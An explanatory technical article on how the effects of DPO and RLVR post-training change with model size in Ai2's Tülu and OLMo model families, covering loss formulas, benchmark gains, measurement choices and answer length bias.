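# How the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards vary with model size in Ai2's Tülu and OLMo models

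## The training stages and how their effects are measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two methods of post-training, which turns a pretrained language model, which can only continue a text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In DPO, the model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those it can confirm as correct. Large models cost too much to train repeatedly, so developers tend to work out the details on small models and then apply the results to large ones. The benefit may not stay the same as model size increases. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers release only the finished model and nothing from the earlier stages.

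The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data, code, settings and checkpoints for its families of chat models. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights, and Ai2 usually releases one per training stage. *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, a post by an Ai2 staff member in the newsletter Interconnects, lists Ai2 among the few organizations that work this openly.

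Each family comes in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. An 8B model has about eight billion parameters. Models of different sizes from one release, trained with the same or nearly the same recipe, form a size ladder.

| Family | Released | Pretrained base | Sizes | Post-training stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | 7B, 13B, 70B | SFT, DPO |
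| Tülu 3 | November 2024 (8B, 70B), January 2025 (405B) | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 (7B, 13B), March 2025 (32B), 2025 (1B) | Ai2's own | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | from late 2025 | Ai2's own | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage in every row. For the two Tülu families, Ai2 did only the post-training, starting from models that Meta had pretrained. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) describes Tülu 2, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) adds RLVR as a third stage. Ai2 built the OLMo models from pretraining onward, with open data throughout (Ai2, *OLMo 2*). Their post-training is based on Tülu's, and the 32B OLMo 2 model used a revised recipe, Tülu 3.1 (Ai2, *OLMo 2 32B*, 2025). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents the newest family,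 which has two lines at each size: Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

There is less evidence about the larger models in each family because training them takes much more computation. Lambert and colleagues report that DPO took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for their 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for their 70B model, about fifteen times as much computation. RLVR on the 405B model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs. Most of their experiments on the composition of the DPO data used the 8B model.

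### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to requests by raising the probability of each token in those answers.

For some of Tülu 3's training examples, Lambert and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a persona, a one-line description of an imagined person, and asked it to write a grade-school math problem to match. GPT-4o then wrote a step-by-step solution, and the problem and solution together made one training example. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024) reports that the whole collection held 939,344 prompts, 57% of them from public sources and the rest synthetic.

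Imitation trains the model only on good answers, so the data do not show what makes one plausible answer worse than another. The next stage is meant to address this limit.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For part of their data, Lambert and colleagues took requests with conditions that a program could check, such as that the answer have exactly three paragraphs, and had GPT-4o rewrite them with one condition relaxed. The response to the original request became the preferred one, and the response to the rewritten request became the rejected one. A rejected response can therefore be well written and still break the original condition.

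For most pairs, four models drawn at random from a pool answered the same prompt. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and one of the lower-rated answers, chosen at random, became the rejected one. In some pairs, one answer came from the Tülu model itself after SFT. The full set of pairs used for a model of a given size is called its preference mix.

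Training then maximizes this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_c) - \beta\, d(y_r)\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the preferred ("chosen") answer and *y_r* the rejected one. The model in training assigns answer *y* the probability π_θ(*y*|*x*), and the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint, assigns it π_ref(*y*|*x*). The difference *d*(*y*) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since DPO began. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developers set.

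At the start of training the two models are identical, so *d* is zero for both answers and σ(0) is 0.5. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, then with β at 0.1 the bracket comes to 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The result depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can rise while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probabilities gives the same value, which keeps the model closer to its reference.

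The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more laborious method. In that method, developers first train a reward model *r* to score answers, such that σ(*r*(*x*, *y_c*) − *r*(*x*, *y_r*)) matches how often a judge prefers *y_c* to *y_r*. Then they train the language model to maximize its average score minus β times its divergence from the reference. The best solution to this second problem is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Solving that for *r* gives β · *d*(*y*) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term and leaves the bracket in the DPO formula. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training.

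From Tülu 3 on, Ai2 used a variant, length-normalized DPO:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \frac{d(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \beta\, \frac{d(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

The only new symbol is |*y*|, the number of tokens in an answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers weigh more in the original formula. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.02, a 100-token answer gains 2 and a 400-token answer gains 8. Dividing by length makes both gains 0.02. Lambert and colleagues say they normalized by length because human and model judges share a bias toward long answers. Per-token averages are smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. The team set it to 5 at all three Tülu 3 sizes. Ettinger and colleagues kept both the formula and the value for the Olmo 3 models whose DPO settings they list.

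### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Each RLVR training example contains a prompt and a way to check the answer, but no example answer to imitate. For a word problem from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the model writes a solution, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. The reward depends only on this comparison, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the full reward. Other prompts set conditions that the response must meet, and each kind of condition has its own checking function. The Tülu 3 RLVR set for the 8B and 70B models contained 7,473 prompts from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH (a collection of competition problems), and 14,973 with checkable conditions.

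The model trains to maximize the average, over the answers it writes, of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function *v* is the verifier, and α is the fixed reward for a correct answer, which Lambert and colleagues set to 10. The reference model is now the DPO checkpoint. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from that reference. It is the average, over answers the current model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. At 0.05, the value used for the 405B model, a divergence of 10 subtracts 0.5 from the reward of 10 for a correct answer. For Olmo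 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, rewarded correct math answers with 1, and added general chat prompts, whose responses a language model grades between 0 and 1, so part of that stage's reward is not strictly verifiable.

Ai2 has used two algorithms to turn rewards into changes to the model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used for Tülu 3, trains a second network, the value model, to predict an answer's reward while the answer is still incomplete. PPO makes an answer more likely if it earns more than predicted and less likely if it earns less, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability. The value model takes memory and computation, so Ai2 used an 8B value model when training the 405B model, as *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) explains. Olmo 3 builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO),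 which needs no value model. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the prediction. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct one earns 1, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original GRPO also divides these scores by the group's standard deviation, but Ettinger and colleagues omitted this step.

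In GRPO, if all eight answers to a prompt are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Which prompts are useful therefore depends on what the model can already do, so a 7B and a 32B model in effect learn from different subsets of the same training set.

### The benchmarks

Eight measures recur in the comparisons between sizes.

- AlpacaEval: the percentage of open-ended requests on which GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer.
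- AlpacaEval 2: a similar win rate against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted so that longer answers get no credit for their length (the length-controlled win rate).
- MT-Bench: GPT-4's average grade, from 1 to 10, for answers in short two-turn conversations.
- MATH: the percentage of competition mathematics problems with a correct final answer.
- GSM8K: the percentage of grade-school word problems with a correct final number.
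- IFEval: the percentage of requests for which the answer meets every checkable condition, such as a set number of paragraphs.
- ToxiGen: the percentage of toxic outputs on prompts meant to draw out hateful text, where lower is better.
- Six-task safety average: Tülu 3's mean accuracy over six tests of refusing harmful requests, two of which (XSTest and WildJailbreakTest) also test answering harmless ones.

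Three of these, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, test tasks similar to those in the RLVR training data. The training prompts come from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH and use the types of condition that IFEval tests. The test questions are separate, and Lambert and colleagues searched their data for overlaps with them. However, they chose the final 8B checkpoint from several saved during the run, based on MATH and IFEval scores, which probably inflates the measured gain slightly.

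Scores also depend on the evaluation setup. Models often solve a MATH problem but give the answer in an unexpected format, so the Tülu 3 evaluation uses three methods to find it. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points compared with the strictest method alone. The Tülu 3 evaluation also puts four worked examples in the MATH prompt and allows 4,096 tokens of output, whereas the Olmo 3 evaluation gives no examples and allows 32,768 tokens. MATH scores from the two releases are therefore not comparable, and model sizes have to be compared within a release.

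### Stage gains and size effects

The basic quantity is the stage gain: the score after a training stage minus the score before it, at one model size. Writing *s* for the score and *N* for the size,

$$g(N) = s_{\text{after}}(N) - s_{\text{before}}(N)$$

The size effect on that gain is the gain at a large size minus the gain at a small one:

$$\Delta = g(N_{\text{large}}) - g(N_{\text{small}})$$

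A positive Δ means that the stage added more at the larger size. Size may not be the cause, because Ai2 also changed parts of its recipes between sizes.

The DPO gain is measured from the SFT checkpoint and the RLVR gain from the DPO checkpoint, so a large RLVR gain can include points that DPO had lost. For example, if DPO lowers a score by 3 points and RLVR then raises it by 5, the RLVR gain is 5, but the two stages together have added only 2.

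Δ is also noisier than a single score because it combines four. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of Δ is 2 points. The actual error is likely somewhat lower where all four checkpoints answer the same questions, because some of the random error cancels. Even so, a Δ of one or two points on a single benchmark is weak evidence that the effect varies with model size.

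A harder problem is the ceiling. No model can score above 100%, so one that starts at 90 has at most 10 points to gain. Besides counting points, one can ask what share of the remaining errors a stage removed, or how far it moved the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Before | After | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
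| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 5% | 15% | 10 | 11% | 1.21 |
| Medium | 50% | 65% | 15 | 30% | 0.62 |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

The large model's odds of a right answer rose from 90:10 to 95:5, or from 9 to 19, so its log-odds rose by log 19 − log 9 = 0.75. Which model improved most depends on the measure. The medium model gained the most points, the large one eliminated the largest share of its errors, and the small one had the largest increase in log-odds, as its odds of a right answer more than tripled.

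A stage's effect can be measured in percentage points, as the share of errors removed, or as the change in log-odds, and none of these is the single correct measure. Ai2 reports points, which give the number of additional questions out of a hundred that a user would see answered correctly. The share of errors removed is informative near the ceiling but makes progress near zero look negligible. Log-odds stretch the scale equally at both ends, which also magnifies noise there, and they can't be used for MT-Bench grades, which aren't percentages. All three measures show the same direction of change at a given size, but they can differ on which size gained more. This is most likely when the larger model starts near the ceiling and gains fewer points. If the larger model starts higher and still gains more points, it must also have removed a larger share of its errors, and its log-odds must also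 have risen more, provided both models started at 50% or above.

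## Tülu 2, 2023: one DPO recipe at 7B, 13B and 70B

Tülu 2 is the oldest of the four families, and its recipe changes least from one size to the next. When Ai2 released it, it was still unclear whether DPO would work on models much larger than 7B. Ivison and colleagues describe their 70B model as the first stable demonstration of the method at that size. They used the settings of Zephyr-Beta, a 7B chat model built on a Mistral base model, at all three sizes. Their first 70B run succeeded with those settings, according to *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects post by one of the developers.

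Each model began as a Llama 2 base model and went through the same 326,154 SFT examples twice. The DPO pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had rated. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the 17 models that wrote those answers. They range from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, and none is a Tülu model, so the pairs did not depend on which model Ai2 was training. DPO ran for three epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 32 pairs and a β of 0.1. It used the original formula, without the length normalization that Ai2 adopted for Tülu 3. Among the training settings, only the SFT learning rate depended on size, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the two smaller models and half that for the 70B. This affects the checkpoint DPO started from, but not DPO itself.

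The Zephyr team chose this recipe's settings for a 7B model, so a 70B model might do better with different ones. Interconnects reports that the 70B model's AlpacaEval score rose by 5 points in the first epoch and 4 in the second, then barely changed in the third, so longer training would probably not have raised it much. Ai2 did only one such run at 70B, so the variation between runs is unknown.

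### Gains and losses at each size

Besides the measures described earlier, Ai2 tested Tülu 2 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), Codex-Eval (short programming problems) and TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages). The table gives the scores before and after DPO, with the gain in brackets. The overall average leaves out MT-Bench and uses 100 minus the ToxiGen score.

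| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 (+11.2) | 78.9 → 89.5 (+10.6) | 86.6 → 95.1 (+8.5) |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 (−0.03) | 6.70 → 7.00 (+0.30) | 7.49 → 7.89 (+0.40) |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 (−1.9) | 53.2 → 39.7 (−13.5) | 53.6 → 35.8 (−17.8) |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 (+0.3) | 55.4 → 55.3 (−0.1) | 67.3 → 67.8 (+0.5) |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 (+0.5) | 46.0 → 49.5 (+3.5) | 73.0 → 71.5 (−1.5) |
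| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 (−3.0) | 49.5 → 49.4 (−0.1) | 68.4 → 66.0 (−2.4) |
| Codex-Eval | 36.9 → 40.0 (+3.1) | 49.0 → 48.9 (−0.1) | 68.5 → 68.9 (+0.4) |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 (−6.5) | 1.7 → 1.1 (−0.6) | 0.5 → 0.2 (−0.3) |
| Overall average | 54.7 → 56.3 (+1.6) | 61.5 → 61.6 (+0.1) | 73.8 → 72.1 (−1.7) |

DPO raised the overall average of the smallest model and lowered that of the largest, but the average is a poor guide here. The seven scores for the 7B DPO model average 57.1, not the 56.3 that Ivison and colleagues print. Either the printed average or one of the scores must be wrong, and if it is the average, the gain at 7B was +2.4. More importantly, the 70B average fell only because of TydiQA. Without TydiQA, the average gains are +3.1 at 7B, +2.4 at 13B and +1.0 at 70B. These still fall with size, but mostly because of ToxiGen and AlpacaEval, where the 70B model had little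 room left to improve.

The TydiQA losses are the largest size effect in the table. Before DPO the 70B model led the 7B by 7 points, and afterwards it trailed by 9. Ivison and colleagues note that they did not deliberately include languages other than English in the SFT or DPO data. That could explain a loss, but not why the larger models lost more. The scoring may also contribute, because TydiQA uses F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and a correct answer scores lower if it is a full sentence rather than a short phrase. DPO lengthened the larger models' answers more, at least on AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a real loss of multilingual ability would produce the same scores.

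On MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and Codex-Eval, DPO changed scores little at any size. On GSM8K, the score rose 3.5 points at 13B and fell 1.5 at 70B. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the 13B model got seven more questions right after DPO and the 70B model three fewer, and differences that small could easily be chance.

ToxiGen results are of little use for judging how DPO's effect varies with size, because SFT had already removed most of the toxic outputs. The Llama 2 base models gave toxic outputs on 77% to 86% of the prompts, according to the classifier that scores the test, and SFT cut this to 7% or less. DPO then removed 93% of the remaining toxic outputs at 7B, 35% at 13B and 60% at 70B, with no consistent trend across sizes. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 70B* states that the developers did not align the models for safety in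 this stage. Training on UltraFeedback doesn't by itself produce low toxicity, since Zephyr-Beta scored 64% after nearly the same DPO training. A very low score isn't necessarily good, because a model can reach it by refusing too much. Interconnects treats anything below 0.5 as a sign of excessive filtering in the training data.

The MT-Bench gains rise with size, but the test has only 80 questions, each with one follow-up. Nearly half of the 70B model's gain comes from reasoning, one of eight categories, where its score rose from 5.5 to 7.0. A repeat of the 13B training gives some idea of the noise. Junrulu, in *Model Card for Reproduced Tulu2 DPO 13B*, started from Ai2's SFT checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback with a different learning rate and batch size. In the model card's evaluation, Ai2's own DPO model gained 0.27 over the SFT checkpoint and the reproduction gained 0.48. That difference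 of 0.21 between two 13B models is about twice the 0.10 difference between Ai2's 13B and 70B gains. The contrast between no gain at 7B and some gain at the larger sizes is more likely to be real than the difference between 13B and 70B, though one run per size isn't enough to confirm it.

### Did the AlpacaEval gain shrink or grow?

DPO helped most on AlpacaEval, but the effect of model size there depends on the measure. At 70B, the model lost 13.4% of its comparisons before DPO and 4.9% afterwards. This 8.5-point gain was the smallest of the three sizes, but it eliminated the largest share of losses, 63%. The model's odds of winning rose from 6.5 to 19.4, an increase of 1.10 in log-odds. At 7B, DPO added 11.2 points, which eliminated 43% of the losses and raised the log-odds by 0.70.

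There is a good reason to prefer log-odds to percentage points when measuring changes in win rate. Unlike an exam score, a win rate depends on the opponent, here text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that a good chat model beats easily. Rating systems such as chess's Elo assume that the log-odds of winning depend only on the difference in strength between the two players. On that assumption, a given improvement shifts the log-odds by the same amount against any opponent, but the percentage points gained depend on how close the match was.

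The Tülu 2 checkpoints can be used to test this, because Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared them with a much stronger opponent. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, they ran the models before and after DPO on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

| Opponent | Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-003 (Ivison and colleagues) | Points gained | 11.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
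| | Share of losses removed | 43% | 50% | 63% |
| | Change in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Hu and colleagues) | Points gained | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| | Share of losses removed | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| | Change in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

In percentage points, the gain from DPO shrinks with model size against the weak opponent and grows against the strong one, although the models are the same. The gains in log-odds vary less, and another comparison supports using them. Junrulu also tested Ai2's 13B checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2 and found a rise from 2.6% to 7.0%, or 4.4 points, while Hu and colleagues found a rise of 6.5 points. In log-odds, the two gains are 1.03 and 0.98.

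The two comparisons still disagree when measured in log-odds, which rise with size in Ai2's comparison and stay flat in the other. They would agree if the Elo assumption held exactly. Some of the disagreement may be due to the judges, which were different versions of GPT-4, and some is probably chance. With 805 prompts, and ignoring that the models answered the same ones, the rise from 0.70 to 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.23 and the fall of 2.7 points has one of about 2.4, so both changes are smaller than two standard errors.

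DPO roughly doubled or tripled the models' odds of winning at every size. There is no sign that this benefit was shrinking by 70B, and only weak evidence that it grew with size.

### Answer length

DPO also made the answers longer. Ivison and colleagues list average lengths on AlpacaEval without naming the unit, but it must be characters. They give 2,041 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Hu and colleagues report that its answers to the same prompts average 363 words. That works out to 5.6 characters per word, which is about right for English text with spaces. Hu and colleagues also measured the length of the Tülu 2 models' answers in words.

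| Size | Characters (Ivison and colleagues) | Growth | Words (Hu and colleagues) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 1,248 → 1,437 | 15% | 204 → 283 | 39% |
| 13B | 1,034 → 1,414 | 37% | 193 → 277 | 44% |
| 70B | 1,011 → 1,414 | 40% | 184 → 267 | 45% |

In Ai2's figures, the growth in answer length rises steeply with model size because the larger models gave shorter answers before DPO and all three gave answers of almost the same length after it. The repeated 1,414 could be a coincidence or a copying error. The conclusion hardly depends on which it is, because the two larger models are also close together after DPO in the second set of measurements.

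Hu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the 7B model's answers by 39%, compared with 15% in Ai2's figures, and added about 80 words at all three sizes. Like Ai2, they found that larger models gave shorter answers before DPO and that answer lengths were close afterward, within 6% of each other. But the steep rise in growth between 7B and 13B appears only in Ai2's figures, and it depends heavily on the 7B model's answer length before DPO.

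The preference pairs alone don't determine how long a model's answers are. The three Tülu 2 models trained on the same pairs and ended at about the same length, but Zephyr-Beta went through nearly the same DPO training on UltraFeedback and its answers average 2,721 characters, almost twice as long as Tülu 2's. Zephyr-Beta had a different base model and different SFT data.

Other experiments also suggest that the data push toward longer answers without setting a target length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) repeats DPO on the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model with UltraFeedback. Answers grew by 40% to 45%, and they kept growing over three epochs. With the same data, answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, stayed at their original length.

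The loss function also affects answer length. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 10% to 40%, and a modified loss produced answers 8% to 38% shorter than ordinary DPO did. Length also depends on how the preferred answer in each training pair is chosen. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), choosing it by GPT-4o's ratings led to answers about 200 characters longer than always choosing the larger model's answer.

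So the length of responses after DPO depends on the preference pairs, the loss, the training duration and the starting model. Tülu 2 kept the first three constant across sizes and trained each starting model on the same SFT data, which is probably why its models' responses ended up so close in length.

### How length inflates judged win rates

Longer answers complicate the AlpacaEval result because model judges tend to prefer them, and AlpacaEval's leaderboard includes a warning about this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias by changing only the prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo and comparing the new answers with its standard ones, so the expected win rate was 50%. The model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible.

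Their correction is the length-controlled win rate that AlpacaEval 2 reports. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

$$\text{log-odds of winning} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in quality between the model *m* and the baseline *b*. The second is the effect of length, with a strength φ estimated separately for each model. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length matters less. The third allows for the difficulty γ of each prompt *x*, which can affect the two models differently. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This correction narrowed the range in the prompting experiment to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation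 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that even with the correction, one model's score varied from 23% to 29% as the requested length changed. Hu and colleagues object to the idea of correcting for length, arguing that a longer answer often wins because it contains more information, which people value too. When they had GPT-4 paste its answer three times in a row, the win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. In their human study, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its standard ones only 11% of the time, whereas the length-controlled win rate was 35%. This gap shows that the corrected rate doesn't measure what users prefer overall. The correction may still work as intended, since it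 estimates the win rate at equal length and the people saw answers of unequal length.

Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each model answer with a reference from its own band. With this method, the Tülu 2 models gained 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points from DPO at 7B, 13B and 70B, each about 1.4 points less than against the ordinary references. In log-odds, the gains were 0.47, 0.55 and 0.57, a third to a half smaller than before. A good part of DPO's apparent benefit therefore came with the added length, but most of it remained, and all three sizes still gained. The log-odds gains rise too little with size to mean much.

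Even with lengths matched, the scores may be biased because GPT-4 both rated the answers in UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. DPO may have taught the models GPT-4's particular preferences. In a blog post from December 2023, Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the scores. As a check, they cite Chatbot Arena, where the 70B DPO model received the same rating as a version of GPT-3.5 and ranked above every other open model. This is good evidence that people liked the largest model, but it doesn't show how DPO's effect varied with size, because the post gives no such rating for the smaller models or for any model before DPO.

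### The 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO

In June 2024, Ai2 returned to Tülu 2 to find out which parts of preference training mattered most. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B model in every experiment, so the results show how much other choices matter at a fixed size, but not how the effects vary with size. They ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the average to 51.5, the worst result, while DPO on a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness raised it to 61.0, the best.

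The study then compared DPO with PPO, using a reward model trained on preference pairs for PPO rather than a verifier as in RLVR. With the same five datasets for both methods, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better in coding (+2.9), safety (+2.3) and reasoning (+1.3), but worse in truthfulness (−2.5).

Only the reward model varied in size. The team trained reward models at 13B and 70B, starting from Tülu 2, with one pair trained on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture of six datasets. To test them directly, the team used each one to select the best of 16 answers from the 13B SFT model. The table shows the resulting average on the benchmarks that need longer answers, followed by the 13B model's scores after PPO with each reward model.

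| Reward model | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The larger reward models were clearly better at picking answers, but the trained model's overall average rose by only 0.6 points with one dataset and 0.2 with the other. GSM8K improved by 5 points in the UltraFeedback pair and hardly at all in the mixture pair. As in 2023, the GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, so those 5 points are probably ten questions out of 200. The team also used a weaker KL penalty with the 70B reward models (a β of 0.0325 instead of 0.05), so size wasn't the only difference. In separate tests of β, weakening the penalty alone raised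 AlpacaEval 2 scores.

The larger reward models were more useful when the training prompts resembled the test. Training with a 70B reward model on questions from the GSM8K training set raised the best 13B model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. Weaker reward models had trouble with prompts unlike those they were trained on. On math questions, RLVR avoids this problem because it uses no reward model.

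The 2024 study doesn't report average answer lengths, but its AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled. When the team extended PPO to three epochs, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but IFEval peaked after half an epoch and GSM8K after one, and both then declined. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 was also the judge, so even with length control, further training could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score while the model got worse at math and at following exact instructions.

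## Tülu 3, 2024 to 2025: preference tuning at 8B, 70B and 405B

Ai2 trained all three Tülu 2 models on the same public preference pairs. For Tülu 3, it made its own pairs and used a different set for each model size. Tülu 3 also starts from stronger base models, uses length-normalized DPO, and extends to 405B, nearly six times the size of the largest Tülu 2 model. Comparisons between its model sizes are less controlled than in Tülu 2, because the data and training settings change along with the number of parameters.

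### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

Lambert and colleagues extended the method behind UltraFeedback to more prompts and newer models. They drew 200,000 to 300,000 prompts from their collection, mixing prompts the model had already seen during SFT with ones it had not. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* lists Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct among the models that answered the prompts, and puts the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000.

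The rejected answer is a random pick from the lower-rated ones, so the gap in quality varies widely between pairs. If four answers to a prompt have mean ratings of 4.75, 4.25, 3.5 and 2, the gap can range from 0.5 to 2.75. Always rejecting the worst answer would widen the gaps, but the model would seldom learn to tell a very good answer from a fairly good one.

Researchers call answers generated by Tülu 3's own SFT model on-policy data, and data generated entirely by other models off-policy data. The usual argument for on-policy data is that it lets DPO train on answers the model is likely to give, including its typical mistakes. Lambert and colleagues found that adding on-policy data gave a better average score than off-policy data alone. On-policy data also depends on model size. The 8B and 70B SFT models each generated answers for their own mix, so the two mixes can contain different answers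 to the same prompt.

DPO also worked better with more unique prompts, and including prompts that the model had not seen in SFT could help. Among the training methods the team compared, length-normalized DPO did best, ahead of PPO, ordinary DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. The differences were small with careful tuning, however, and the team chose DPO partly because it was simple and took little compute.

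### What changed with model size

Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* gives the nearly exact training command for each model. All three runs made one pass through their data, with the same β and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell steadily. The other main settings differed:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 | separate mix, size not stated |
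| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pairs per batch | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| GPUs | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| Updates to the weights | about 2,120 | about 2,610 | unknown |

The 70B mix has 62,893 more pairs than the 8B mix, the net result of two changes. Lambert and colleagues added 82,783 pairs built on prompts that they had not used in SFT, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They also left out 19,890 pairs that train a model to follow exact conditions.

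The command for the 405B model loads a dataset called "405b_preference_mix" but does not list its contents. Ai2 describes the recipe as very similar to the one for the smaller models, with both on-policy and off-policy pairs. This description does not specify how many pairs there were or which models wrote the answers.

The hardware setup may explain the larger batch at 405B. The command puts one pair on each of 256 GPUs and updates the weights after every pass, so 256 was the smallest batch possible with this setup. At 8B, each of the 8 GPUs processed 16 pairs before an update, for a batch of 128.

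Ai2 says it could do little tuning at 405B because of the cost, so it followed the principle of using lower learning rates for larger models. It apparently made more than one attempt, because the checkpoint from which RLVR started at this size is named "405b_dpo_v4".

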